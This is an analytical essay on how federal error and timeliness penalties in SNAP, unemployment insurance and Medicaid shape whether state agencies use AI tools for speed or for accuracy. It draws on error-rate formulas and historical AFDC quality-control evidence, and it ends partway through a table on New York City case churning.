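# How penalties on organizations steer AI use toward speed or accuracy in decisions about people

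## Who decides, who is penalized and where AI comes in

State agencies, insurers and the contractors they hire decide which Americans get food aid, unemployment pay and medical coverage, and a growing number of them use AI for some part of the job. A federal department or a state government can penalize them financially or put them under a corrective plan when they decide too slowly or make too many errors. The question is whether these penalties lead organizations to use AI to clear cases faster or to get more of them right.

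Much of the evidence comes from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food aid program. Roughly 36 million people receive SNAP benefits, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. States run the program under federal rules, and the federal government has historically paid the full cost of benefits. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) supervises the states through its Food and Nutrition Service, which it renamed the Food and Nutrition Administration in June 2026.

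### One application, from filing to decision

A SNAP application needs only a name, an address and a signature to be valid. Once it is filed, the state has 30 days to decide, or seven if the household's need is immediate. The state must first offer an interview, which USDA's *State SNAP Interview Toolkit* (2023) ranks as the most important step. It may not approve anyone without an interview or refuse anyone without offering one. This holds even when the form suggests that the person does not qualify, because people leave things off forms and misread questions. If a household's bills exceed its income, for instance, the caseworker should ask whether a relative is helping out.

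An applicant who misses the appointment gets a notice and has to rebook. If the applicant does not respond, the state sends a refusal on day 30. A refusal for a missed interview, form or document, without a finding that the applicant is ineligible, is called a procedural denial.

Next, the caseworker tells the applicant what proof to send, such as pay stubs, and the applicant has ten days to send it. USDA's *SNAP* (2024), a guide to timeliness for state agencies, shows that this step uses up the month because a mailed request takes two to five days to arrive and an incomplete reply means a second request. The caseworker then decides who belongs to the household, adds up income and deductions, calculates the benefit, and approves or refuses the application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), approved households receive benefits back to the month they applied. Most have another interview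 at least once a year.

Unemployment claims work similarly, except that the former employer can dispute the worker's account of why the job ended. An adjudicator then has to go back to one or both sides for facts, which can take weeks (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation as Due Process*).

AI can enter at almost any of these points. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) ranks possible uses by how much each is likely to sway the outcome, from software that turns a scanned form into text to a system that decides a claim alone. Toward the lower end, a model summarizes or translates the file. Other tools answer the caseworker's policy questions. In May 2026, the civic technology nonprofit Code for America announced such a tool, built on Anthropic's Claude, and it plans to add document review and letters to recipients, according to StateScoop's *Code For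 America partners with Anthropic on AI tools for SNAP caseworkers* (2026).

Flagging cases is closer to the decision. Michigan has a system that marks likely errors in a case before the state approves it, and Nevada's gives cases a risk score so that staff can start with the riskiest. Drafting is closer still. Georgia uses a software robot, which follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, to fill in some renewal cases and mark mismatches. A caseworker then reviews and certifies them, according to USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025). A model that proposed "approve" or "refuse" would be even closer to the decision.

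How dangerous a mistake is depends on more than how close the AI is to the decision. A wrong flag at least leads a person to recheck the file. But when a summary leaves out a rent payment that should have raised the benefit, a caseworker who reads only the summary has no reason to check the file.

By law, a person must still interview SNAP applicants and determine their eligibility. That person must be a state civil servant hired under a merit system, although USDA has invited states to propose trials with other staff. A state also needs federal approval before it uses AI in SNAP work. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan has asked whether the state obtained that approval, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

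### Four parties and one penalty

Michigan's SNAP program involves an AI maker, a deploying organization, caseworkers and applicants. Google makes the AI platform. The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services is the deploying organization, and it uses a case-reading tool that runs on Google's platform for SNAP files. The department's eligibility staff are the caseworkers, and the department insists that they remain responsible for every decision. Michigan Advance had to ask more than once to get the department to name the software (*Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026).

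Under a 2025 budget law, states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits if their payment errors run too high. Google does not share that cost, and neither does the caseworker, whose civil-service salary does not depend on the state's error rate. The penalty affects the caseworker only through things that managers control: how many cases they expect each day, which case comes next, what supervisors review, and what the software displays.

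To help states meet deadlines, a USDA guide suggests that they automatically flag a case with no interview as it nears day 20, flag it again near day 28, and give supervisors lists of late cases by worker. Staff in one state had been taking the oldest cases first and kept reopening the same unfinished files, so the agency assigned some workers to cases that were ready to process. Timeliness improved. Any harm from working in this order would fall on people with messy files.

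Error penalties reach caseworkers in the same way, and a caseworker may see a warning on the screen without knowing about the federal penalty behind it. In Pennsylvania, supervisors now get a daily report of cases with likely faults, such as a missing signature or a miscalculated wage, according to Times Observer's *State unveils system to reduce SNAP error rates* (2025). Staff can then fix these cases before they go to quality control, the official re-examination of a random sample. Such pressure predates the 2025 law. Wisconsin DHS (2022), the state's health department, had already asked the consultancy Deloitte for a tool that would let supervisors assign a second review before staff confirmed a case.

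An organization can also have to answer for a tool that its own staff do not understand. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer, successfully sued Arkansas over the algorithm it used to set hours of home care. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), he recalls that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked. If such an agency had been fined for errors, its staff would still not have known where to look for them.

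### Late, too generous, or wrongly refused

When a decision comes late, the applicant bears nearly all the loss. Back payment eventually replaces the money, but it arrives too late to pay for groceries the household needed two months earlier. Ho and colleagues report that at the start of the pandemic, about 250,000 applicants for unemployment benefits waited more than seventy days for a first payment.

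When a decision is too generous, taxpayers lose. So far these have been federal taxpayers. Lieb (2026), in *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*, reports that states with high error rates will bear some of the loss from October 2027, when the new cost sharing begins. The household can also lose, since the state may claim the overpayment back. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, argues that improper payments affect low-income households most. The definition of the payment error rate partly supports this, because it includes underpayments as well as overpayments, and an underpaid household receives less than it is owed.

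A wrongful denial, the refusal or ending of a benefit for someone who qualifies, harms only that person. USDA tracks a similar problem through the case and procedural error rate, the share of sampled denials, terminations and suspensions in which the state made the wrong decision or mishandled the procedure or the notice. Ho and colleagues report that the rate was 34 percent in 2019 and 45 percent in 2023. USDA does not penalize states for a persistently high rate. The rate overstates how many eligible people were wrongly denied, because some of the people counted were ineligible and only received a faulty notice.

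Refusals are also left out of the two numbers that states worry about most. The payment error rate, as USDA's *SNAP Efficiency and Effectiveness Measures* defines it, covers only households that take part in SNAP. The main federal timeliness rate covers only applications that the state approved. If a caseworker still has a doubtful file on day 29, approving it in a hurry risks a payment error and approving it the next week makes the case late, but refusing it worsens neither number. The applicant can appeal, and the refusal may show up in the case and procedural error rate, which costs the state nothing.

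Starting in 2013, Michigan used an automated unemployment system, MiDAS, to accuse about 40,000 people of fraud within two years. The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of the cases and found no fraud in 93 percent of them. More than 1,000 of the accused declared bankruptcy, according to Michigan Public. Claimants had to pay at once, but the state did not finalize a settlement until 2024, about a decade later, when it agreed to pay $20 million to 3,000 people.

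### Why effort follows the measurement

Most of this rests on an idea from the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), who use home renovation as an example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Builders often run late, which is miserable for the owner, yet renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. They argue that this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality, while homeowners mostly cannot. A builder offered a bonus for finishing a renovation by June may well meet the deadline but lay the tiles carelessly.

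In the formal argument, the builder divides attention between care, t₁, which nobody can measure, and punctuality, t₂, which the owner can. The builder's own cost, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, and up to a point the builder does not mind working, so a flat fee is enough to get some effort. The owner pays β + αx, where β is the flat fee, x is measured punctuality and α is the bonus rate. If α is above zero, only time spent on punctuality earns a bonus, though care takes just as much effort, so t₁ falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care at all is worth nothing to the owner, so the owner does best to pay no bonus. With α = 0, the builder has no reason to favor either task and will split the time as the owner asks.

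That assumption is extreme. A careless renovation is still worth something, and so is a hasty SNAP decision. Their more general result does without it. When nobody can measure the second task, and the worker still puts some effort into both, the right bonus on the first rises and falls with

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. C₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder each task gets when the worker does more of the other. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink, possibly to zero. If doing one well makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should grow.

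In a benefits office, speed and accuracy compete only some of the time, and how much they compete is an empirical question. Time spent rereading a file leaves less time for other cases in the queue. But a careful interview can avoid a second request for documents, which can push a case past day 30. An AI tool that reads pay stubs also changes the balance by saving staff time, which the theory predicts will go to whatever managers measure.

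SNAP does not fit the model perfectly. Caseworkers get a salary and no bonus, which is roughly what Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for work that is hard to measure. They add that employers then rely on rules and restrictions instead. The state faces something like α and passes the pressure down to caseworkers. Wrongful refusals can also be measured, and USDA samples them every year, but it attaches no money to the result. Even so, effort should shift from avoiding wrongful refusals toward avoiding wrong payments, much as the model predicts.

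### Two claims and the case against each

SNAP's largest penalty is for wrong payments, not delay, which gives states a reason to use AI for accuracy. People who worry about AI in benefits offices tend to expect penalties to push organizations to use it for speed. Michigan responded to the SNAP penalty by adding an AI tool to check cases. David Knezek, the state's chief operating officer for health and human services, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had done 17,500 case reads in three months, all before the money went out, and that about 1,500 reads had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors.

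On the other side, Ho and colleagues mention a state agency that claimed its system had taught itself the eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog in one month. Also, the accuracy Michigan is buying is accuracy in payments. Phil Mayer, a lawyer at the ACLU of Michigan, worries that the state has an incentive to deny benefits in error. The payment error rate would not reveal such denials. The claim about speed may be wrong for SNAP, while a related claim, that penalties pull effort away from preventing wrongful refusals, may be right.

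A second claim, that the deploying organization's incentives matter more than the quality of the model, is harder to defend the more accurate the model is. Suppose caseworkers approve 1,000 AI-prepared cases without checking them. They pass on 100 errors if the model is wrong one time in ten, but only one if it is wrong one time in a thousand, and then their failure to check hardly matters. Models have improved quickly enough to make this a serious objection.

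The tools that states have used performed far below that level. A USDA study of software for flagging risky SNAP cases found that the tools in Kansas and Missouri were not effective at identifying cases with errors. Rhode Island's was, but it also flagged cases that had none. These results are poor evidence of what a current model can do, and Michigan, which has one, has not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. Even a model that catches every overpayment won't help a family that the state wrongly refused unless the organization also has it read refusals.

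## What a late decision and a wrong decision cost the organization

To predict how a penalty will affect an organization's use of AI, it helps to list what each kind of failure costs the organization. For a benefits office, the list should cover late decisions, overpayments, underpayments and wrongful denials. Each entry should give the official measure that counts the failure, what the organization pays for it, and when. The most useful figure is how much the organization would save by preventing one more failure, because a manager weighs that saving against the price of a new tool or another hour of staff time. This saving can be zero even when the total penalty is large. A state can owe hundreds of millions of dollars for its errors and still save nothing by preventing a thousand more.

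### Late decisions

Within 30 days of applying for SNAP, an approved household must have a working benefit card, a PIN and money in its account. A household in immediate need must have them within seven days. A state that mails its cards therefore has to finish the casework a few days early. Renewals also have a deadline, because benefits should continue without a gap.

USDA's main timeliness rate is the share of approvals that were on time. USDA calculates it from the quality control sample, and the result arrives about four months later. States calculate the same share for all their approved cases. A separate report to USDA counts overdue decisions by how late they were, including renewals and denials of ineligible applicants.

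Neither timeliness rate includes applications that are overdue and still undecided. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications from eligible households in May, approves 900 on time and leaves the other 100 undecided. Its timeliness rate is 100 percent. If it approves those 100 in July, along with 900 newer ones that are on time, its rate for July is 90 percent. An AI tool that helps clear a backlog will therefore lower the official rate at first, and an office that cared only about the rate would use the tool on new applications.

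USDA advises states to track their backlogs separately and suggests assigning staff to clear them. Some families now wait months for a decision, according to *Congress Shouldn't Ignore Worsening Hunger Crisis in Year-End Funding Package*, a December 2026 statement from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that opposes the recent SNAP cuts.

A state with a low timeliness rate must write a corrective action plan that identifies the causes of delay and how the state will fix them. If a state keeps breaking the rules, federal law lets USDA withhold some of its contribution to the program's administrative costs. Applicants can also sue. At the end of 2024, a federal judge ordered Alaska to meet the SNAP deadlines after residents sued over long delays. None of these consequences has a set dollar amount per late case, so a manager can't easily compare them with the cost of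 a tool. But applicants can sue within months, much sooner than the state gets the bill for payment errors.

USDA's threat to withhold money has also become weaker. The 2025 budget law cut the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50 to 25 percent, starting in October 2026, which leaves USDA with about half as much to withhold. *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026), an analysis of the law by an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimates that the new rule would have cut federal payments for these costs in fiscal year 2023 by $2.6 billion, from $5.2 billion.

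The cut also means a state now pays 75 cents of each dollar spent on caseworkers, up from 50. It pays the same share for software, so the cut does not make AI cheaper relative to staff. But an agency with less federal money may have to handle the same number of cases with fewer people, which would make any time-saving tool more attractive, whatever the penalties for errors.

### Wrong payments

The payment error rate also comes from the quality control sample. State reviewers examine the cases first. USDA then rechecks some of them and adjusts the state's figure if the two sets of results differ. Corinth writes the rate as

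R = Σ f(Bᵢ) / Σ Bᵢ

Here Bᵢ is the benefit that household i received, Bᵢ* is the correct benefit, and f(Bᵢ) is the amount that counts as an error. That amount is |Bᵢ − Bᵢ*|, so overpayments and underpayments both count, but for an eligible household a difference of $58 or less counts as zero. The $58 tolerance is for fiscal year 2026, and USDA updates it every year.

The tolerance excludes mistakes of $58 or less from the state's total, but larger mistakes count in full, so a $59 mistake adds $59. If a caseworker reduces a mistake from $90 to $60, the total falls by $30. Reducing it by another $5 removes the remaining $60. The tolerance doesn't apply to ineligible households, whose whole benefit counts as an error.

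The 2025 law uses this rate to set the share of its SNAP benefits that each state pays. The last column below shows how many states, including the District of Columbia, had each rate in fiscal year 2025, according to Corinth's list.

| Payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | Number in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 percent | 0 percent | 9 |
| 6 to just under 8 percent | 5 percent | 6 |
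| 8 to just under 10 percent | 10 percent | 16 |
| 10 percent or more | 15 percent | 20, of which 7 were above 13.33 percent |

Those seven matter because of a temporary exemption. A state whose error rate was above 13.33 percent in fiscal 2025 pays nothing until fiscal 2029, and a state above that rate in fiscal 2026 pays nothing until fiscal 2030. Congress reportedly added the exemption to win the votes of senators from Alaska, which has the highest error rate in the country.

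As a result, a state could lose money by improving. Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New York all had error rates above 13.33 percent in fiscal 2024. The next year, all four lowered their rates to between 12 and 13.33 percent, where the exemption does not apply and the share is 15 percent. They could still avoid the 15 percent charge for fiscal 2028 if their 2026 rate is below 10 percent or back above 13.33 percent. Corinth points out that a state can't legally make errors on purpose, and that one that tried but didn't get above 13.33 percent would owe the higher bill. Still, a state already above 13.33 percent had little financial reason to buy an accuracy tool in 2026.

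### When the bill arrives

The federal fiscal year runs from October through September and takes its name from the year in which it ends. Cost sharing begins in fiscal 2028, that is, in October 2027. A state's share normally depends on its error rate three years earlier, but the first years have special rules:

| Year of the bill | Year of the errors that set the share |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2028 | 2025 or 2026, whichever is better for the state |
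| Fiscal 2029 | 2026 |
| Fiscal 2030 | 2027 |
| Fiscal 2031 | 2028 |

Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, 2026, so states have already made the payments that will determine their shares for the first two years, although they may not learn the official results until the middle of 2027. An AI tool installed this winter to check for errors cannot lower a state's share until fiscal 2030. The state pays for the tool now and sees any saving on its benefit bill about three years later, possibly under a different governor.

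Congress may also change the schedule. On December 6, 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released a compromise farm bill, which sets farm and food aid policy. Section 4102 of the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (2026), "State cost share delay," would move the start of cost sharing from 2028 to 2030, according to Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026). The delay would apply to every state, including those with low error rates.

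The two parties had fought over this for months. In August, a Senate panel rejected an earlier version in a partisan split over cost sharing (Roll Call, *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing*, 2026). Republicans then offered a one-year delay and, after the November midterm elections, agreed to two years (Higham, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, 2026).

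As of December 8, 2026, the bill had not passed. Senate leaders wanted to include it in a year-end package that would also keep the government funded. But the Senate scrapped a procedural vote planned for December 7, and the House was moving ahead with a funding bill that left out the farm bill, according to *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026). The House Freedom Caucus, a group of more than 30 conservative Republicans, opposes the delay and argues that it would leave taxpayers paying for badly run state programs. *New version of farm bill delays Republicans' SNAP changes by two years*, in The Highland County Press, reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that cost sharing could save the federal government up to $41 billion over a decade.

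The 2025 schedule is still the law. If the delay passes, it could save some states hundreds of millions of dollars without changing what their offices should do today. Under the current schedule, a state's share for fiscal 2030 depends on its errors in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. If Congress cancels states' first two bills but keeps that rule, caseworkers' errors this winter will still determine the first bill states pay. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the top Democrat on the Senate committee, says the deal gives states two years to reduce their error rates. That description would be more accurate if Congress also based the first bill on a later year's errors.

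### What a lower error rate is worth

Arizona paid out about $2.0 billion in SNAP benefits in fiscal 2025 and had an error rate of 10.8 percent. The table shows what a state of that size would owe each year at different error rates if its benefits stayed the same.

| Error rate | Dollars in error | State's share | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 percent | $216 million | 15 percent | $300 million |
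| 9.9 percent | $198 million | 10 percent | $200 million |
| 8.1 percent | $162 million | 10 percent | $200 million |
| 7.9 percent | $158 million | 5 percent | $100 million |
| 5.9 percent | $118 million | 0 percent | $0 |

Cutting the error rate from 10.8 to 9.9 percent removes $18 million of errors and saves the state $100 million. Cutting it further to 8.1 percent removes another $36 million of errors but saves the state nothing. Removing the next $4 million of errors saves another $100 million because it brings the rate below 8 percent. Once the rate is below 6 percent, the state gets no further reward for reducing it.

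A state that knew its exact error rate would have no financial reason to lower it from 9.9 to 8.1 percent unless it expected to get below 8. In practice the rate is estimated from a sample, so a cautious state has some reason to aim well below a threshold. Even so, the value of an accuracy tool depends heavily on the state's starting rate. A state at 10.2 percent should be eager to buy a tool that can prevent $10 million of errors a year, while a state at 9.5 percent might prefer one that speeds up its late cases.

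Michigan's rate was 9.89 percent in fiscal 2025, so an increase of about a tenth of a point would have put it in the top band. A tenth of a point on a $2.0 billion program is $2 million. At the pace of its first three months, the state's AI checking tool would catch roughly $600,000 in potential errors a year. Its effect would be several times larger if each error would otherwise have recurred every month until the household's next renewal. But unless the tool catches much more than it did in those first months, it could make a difference only to a state already very near a threshold.

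### What the formula rewards

Corinth shows that the formula also gives states some less obvious incentives. Let E be a state's total dollars in error and T its total benefits, so that its rate is E/T. Now suppose the state enrolls one more household, with a benefit of b and an expected error of e. The new rate is (E + e)/(T + b). This is lower than the old rate when

T(E + e) < E(T + b)

Multiplying out and canceling ET from both sides leaves Te < Eb, or

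e/b < E/T

Enrolling a household lowers the state's error rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. In a state with a 10 percent error rate, enrolling a household with a $300 benefit lowers the rate if its expected error is less than $30. The state therefore has a reason to seek out very poor families, who qualify for large benefits, as long as their circumstances are easy to verify, and to avoid eligible people whose circumstances are hard to verify.

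The cutoff can be harsh. Suppose a caseworker is sure how much a household should get if it is eligible, but not sure that it is eligible. If it is not, the whole benefit counts as an error, so e/b is the probability that the household is ineligible. A state with a 10 percent error rate that cared only about that rate would turn away a household with an 11 percent chance of being ineligible, even though 89 percent of such households qualify. The cutoff falls with the error rate, so at 6 percent the state would turn away any household with more than a 6 percent chance of being ineligible.

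States can't legally refuse people on the basis of a probability, but they can ask doubtful households for more documents, which some eligible people will fail to send. An AI tool that scores the risk of error would help states pick out these households. One that verified income quickly could have the opposite effect. If it reduced a household's expected error from 15 to 5 percent of its benefit, a state with a 10 percent error rate would have a reason to enroll that household rather than avoid it.

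The formula also penalizes underpayments more than overpayments. If a household should get $300 and the state pays $400, the error is $100 out of $400, or 25 percent. If the state pays $200, the error is $100 out of $200, or 50 percent. The same thing happens on a small scale when the household is one of a million. An underpayment of d adds d to the errors and takes d away from total benefits, which in a state with rate R has about the same effect as d(1 + R) dollars of additional error. An overpayment of x adds x to both, which has the effect of x(1 − R). The two do equal damage when

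x = d × (1 + R)/(1 − R)

At an error rate of 10 percent, a $100 underpayment raises the rate as much as a $122 overpayment. At 15 percent, the matching overpayment is $135.

Small overpayments even lower a state's error rate. If a state gives an eligible household $58 too much, the error falls within the tolerance and counts as zero, but the $58 still goes into total benefits. In Corinth's illustration, a million households receive $300 million a month, $30 million of it in error, for a rate of 10 percent. If the state gave an extra $58 to half a million households it had been paying correctly, its rate would fall to about 9.1 percent.

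It would be illegal for a state to do this on purpose. But when a rent receipt is hard to read or a worker's hours vary, somebody has to choose between two plausible figures. An AI tool tuned to minimize the payment error rate could end up favoring the figure that gives the household a larger benefit. The household would gain, whoever pays for the benefits would lose, and the error rate would fall. Corinth proposes dividing the errors by the benefits that households should have received, instead of the benefits they did receive. Small overpayments would then no longer improve the rate, and overpayments and underpayments would count equally.

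### The price of a wrongful denial

Corinth argues that a state's error rate rises when it refuses an eligible household that it would have paid correctly. The refusal adds nothing to the errors in the numerator, but it removes error-free dollars from the benefits in the denominator. Corinth is responding to critics of cost sharing, who often say that wrongful denials cost a state nothing. The economist Justin Wolfers, whom Corinth quotes, writes that when a state wrongly denies a family, "that doesn't show up in the error rate."

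Wrongly refusing an eligible household raises a state's error rate, but the effect is small. In a state with a 10 percent error rate, refusing a household that should get $300 raises the rate by as much as $30 of additional error would. Paying $300 to an ineligible household raises it by as much as $270 would. A caseworker who can't tell whether a household qualifies therefore raises the rate nine times as much by wrongly approving it as by wrongly refusing it. At a 6 percent error rate, the ratio is nearly 16 to one.

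The same arithmetic makes it hard for a state to improve its rate by enrolling more people. Our $2.0 billion state could lower its rate from 10.8 percent to just below 10 percent by preventing a little over $16 million in errors. To do so through enrollment alone, it would have to pay out over $160 million in additional benefits with no errors that counted toward the rate.

From fiscal 2028, some states will also save money directly by refusing people. A state that pays 10 percent of benefits saves $30 a month when it refuses a household that should get $300. Whether this outweighs the damage to the state's error rate depends on where that rate falls among the bands. In the example above, going from 10.8 to 5.9 percent removes $98 million of errors and saves $300 million, or about $3 for each dollar of error. At $3 per dollar, the damage from the refusal costs the state about $90, so it does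 better to enroll the household. But a state in the middle of a band gains nothing from a slightly better rate, so refusing the household saves it money. The critics are closer to the truth about these states, while Corinth's correction matters most for states near a threshold. His comparison of caseloads has not found that states with more at stake cut their rolls by more.

The case and procedural error rate counts wrongful denials, but it gives faulty notices the same weight. The 2023 national rate, often quoted as 44 or 45 percent, could mean about 40 faulty notices and five wrong decisions in every 100 denials, or the reverse.

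Faulty denial letters matter because people who don't know why the state refused them can't easily appeal. But an agency could use AI to write better letters and sharply cut its case and procedural error rate without giving food aid to one more eligible family. A penalty for wrongful denials would first require separating them from faulty letters.

### The SNAP price list

The table below is for a state with an error rate of 10 percent. For each failure, the middle column gives the amount of additional error that would raise the payment error rate just as much. The last column lists the other consequences, including the share of benefits the state may have to pay starting in fiscal 2028.

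| Failure | Effect on the payment error rate | Other consequences for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an eligible household late | None | A possible corrective action plan, loss of administrative money or lawsuit |
| Paying $300 to an ineligible household | $270 | Pays its share of the $300 |
| Underpaying a household by $100 | $110 | Saves its share of the $100 |
| Overpaying an eligible household by $100 | $90 | Pays its share of the $100 |
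| Overpaying an eligible household by $58 | Lowers it by $5.80 | Pays its share of the $58 |
| Refusing an eligible household that should get $300 | $30 | Saves its share of the $300; a possible appeal; a case and procedural error, with no comparable charge |

Multiplying the middle column by what a state saves per dollar of error avoided converts it to money. That saving averages about $5.60 for a state whose error rate falls from 10.8 to 9.9 percent, and is zero for one whose rate falls from 9.9 to 8.1 percent.

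A SNAP agency near a threshold can save $100 million by making slightly fewer payment errors, but it cannot save a comparable amount by deciding sooner. For such an agency, at least, the list does not support the claim that penalties push AI use toward speed. The claim is more plausible for an agency in the middle of a band. Spending a little more on accuracy may save it nothing, while a federal official or a judge may be demanding faster decisions.

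### Unemployment insurance and Medicaid

Unemployment insurance has numerical targets for both speed and quality. The US Department of Labor expects states to make 87 percent of first payments within 14 or 21 days, depending on whether the state has an unpaid waiting week. States should also settle at least 80 percent of questions about claims, such as why the job ended, within 21 days. Reviewers score a sample of these decisions out of 100, based on how well the adjudicator gathered the facts, applied the law and explained the result. At least 75 percent of decisions should score 95 or more. The sample includes refusals, so refusing a claim without asking for the worker's side can lower the state's score.

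A state that misses either kind of target usually has to write a corrective action plan. The Social Security Act also allows the department to stop a state's administrative grants if the state denies benefits to entitled people in a substantial number of cases. Wrongful denials can therefore lose a state federal money, which they cannot do under SNAP's error rate. But this penalty is hard to impose, because taking away the money a state needs to run its program would hurt the same people. Missing a speed target carries much the same formal penalty as missing a quality target, so the federal targets alone give little reason to expect an unemployment agency to use AI for one over the other.

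In Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, a state has 45 days to decide most applications and 90 if the decision depends on a disability. If a state's erroneous payments exceed 3 percent of its Medicaid spending, the federal government can take back its share of the excess. Federal officials have been able to waive this penalty, but the 2025 budget law limits waivers starting in fiscal 2030. It also widens the definition of an error to include payments for people whose files don't contain enough information to confirm they are eligible.

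Medicaid's penalty has no bands. For a state with an error rate above 3 percent, each additional dollar of error costs roughly the federal share of that dollar, usually at least 50 cents. An AI tool that prevents $1 million of errors would save a state with a 5 percent error rate about as much as one with an 8 percent rate. That gives states a steadier reason to invest in accuracy than SNAP does. But because a missing document can now turn a payment into an error, a state has a reason both to use AI to find the document and to drop the patient who didn't send it. Under this rule, a state that wrongly drops an eligible patient loses only the 3 cents of tolerated error that each dollar of the patient's care would have added.

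## What caseworkers did when errors were penalized

The federal government began threatening states with penalties for welfare errors in 1973, so there are decades of evidence on how benefits offices respond. Much of it concerns Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which gave cash to poor families, most of them with one parent absent, until Congress replaced it in 1996. States ran the program, and the federal government paid more than half the cost. The same state agency often also ran food stamps, which was renamed SNAP in 2008.

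These offices worked without AI under a penalty much like SNAP's, and their managers had to decide what staff should spend time on. An agency that buys an AI tool under such a penalty faces the same decision, but has more capacity to carry it out.

### A penalty that states rarely paid

In 1973, the federal welfare department said it would withhold money from states that made too many AFDC errors. It set limits of 3 percent for payments to ineligible families and 5 percent for overpayments to eligible ones. Maryland sued, and in 1976 a court struck down both limits but left the government free to set reasonable ones. Congress later imposed a single limit of 3 percent, starting in fiscal 1984.

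The measured national AFDC error rate fell from 16.5 percent in 1973 to 6 percent in 1984, according to *Issues and Alternatives for Reforming Quality Control Systems* (1986), a report from GAO, Congress's auditors. The rate counted only overpayments to eligible families and payments to ineligible ones, while today's SNAP rate also includes underpayments.

In early 1986, the Reagan administration expected the penalties for fiscal years 1981 to 1988 to reach about $2.5 billion across AFDC, Medicaid and food stamps, with AFDC making up about half. But states asked for waivers, appealed and sued, and the government collected very little. *Charles Dickens Meets Franz Kafka*, Dehavenon's study of welfare in New York City, reports that by 1990 states owed more than $1 billion in AFDC penalties and Congress had suspended collection.

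According to an earlier GAO summary, *Management of the AFDC Program*, the threat of penalties got states to start programs to reduce errors. Errors fell, but in 1986 GAO called the threat's effect on them unclear. Offices still reorganized in response to penalties they mostly never paid, so caseworkers may not notice much difference if Congress delays SNAP cost sharing by two years.

### More documents and more closed cases

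Quality control reviewers checked payments by reading the file and then investigating outside the office, but they usually checked refusals by reading only the file. A refusal counted as correct if it followed state policy, so a state that required a certain document could turn away an eligible mother who lacked it without making an official error. States that required more documents could make more such refusals. Even when reviewers found a wrongful refusal, the state paid no penalty.

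Asking for another document was therefore a safe choice for a caseworker with a doubtful file. Simon represented welfare recipients in Massachusetts from 1979 to 1981, and his *Legality, Bureaucracy, and Class in the Welfare System* (1983) describes the result there. The state listed thirty possible documents, and a typical applicant had to produce about half of them and deal with five or six other bureaucracies to get them.

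One of Simon's examples is a mother whose four children attended four schools. Three times in six months, she had brought letters from all four schools to prove that the children were enrolled. The next time, she brought only three because it was August and the fourth school's office was closed. Her caseworker stopped the grant. When the school reopened and the mother brought the fourth letter, the caseworker told her it was too late. She could have gotten the grant back immediately by filing a new application with a different unit, but the caseworker didn't mention this until after the checks had stopped.

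Simon was a lawyer for people the system had failed, and he warns against judging a system by its worst cases. His account of what the whole department did in 1979 is better evidence. That year, the federal government announced that Massachusetts had an AFDC error rate of 14.9 percent and might have to pay nearly $5 million. About 41 percent of the errors were "paper errors," meaning the file had no proof that a family member had applied for a Social Security number or registered for a job program. Fixing all of these would have lowered the rate to about 8.8 percent without changing what any eligible family received.

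The department pulled every recipient's file and threatened to cut off anyone whose papers were missing, without asking the Social Security office whether these people already had numbers. Federal reviewers blamed the department for 71 percent of the Social Security errors and 96 percent of the job-program errors, and in many instances it had lost the document. Recipients stood in long lines at three offices, and those who were confused or slow lost their benefits, at least for a while. The penalty gave the department no reason to prefer finding a document over ending a grant, because a family that had left the program could no longer count as an error.

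The penalty for errors also made the department slower, because the campaign had caseworkers checking files for missing papers, which left them less time to respond to recipients. They had already been too busy to meet deadlines for responding, for example when someone reported a stolen check, and the department had recently settled a lawsuit over this failure.

Reviewers also made caseworkers more cautious by not explaining their decisions. Massachusetts had to count a child's bank account against the family's grant only if the money was "actually and currently available." Whether it was available could be a difficult legal question when a grandparent or an aunt had opened the account. Reviewers cited many errors of this kind without saying how they had decided, and some caseworkers responded by counting every account.

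Caution did not always hurt recipients. For a few months in 1980, Boston caseworkers mistakenly believed they needed three pay stubs before they could reduce the grant of a recipient who reported a raise. Families kept their full grants in the meantime, so the caseworkers' attempt to follow the paperwork rules led to incorrect payments.

### Churning in New York City

When a welfare office closes cases over paperwork, some of the people affected still qualify, and many of them soon reapply. New York City's welfare agency called this churning. Dehavenon, an anthropologist, estimated how common it was, using the agency's figures for AFDC and Home Relief, a cash program for people who did not qualify for AFDC.

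| Year | Average caseload | Cases closed for procedural reasons | Cases reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 330,377 | 72,660 | 64,800 |
| 1977 | 360,625 | 169,716 | 129,240 |
| 1986 | 386,654 | 191,280 | 181,590 |

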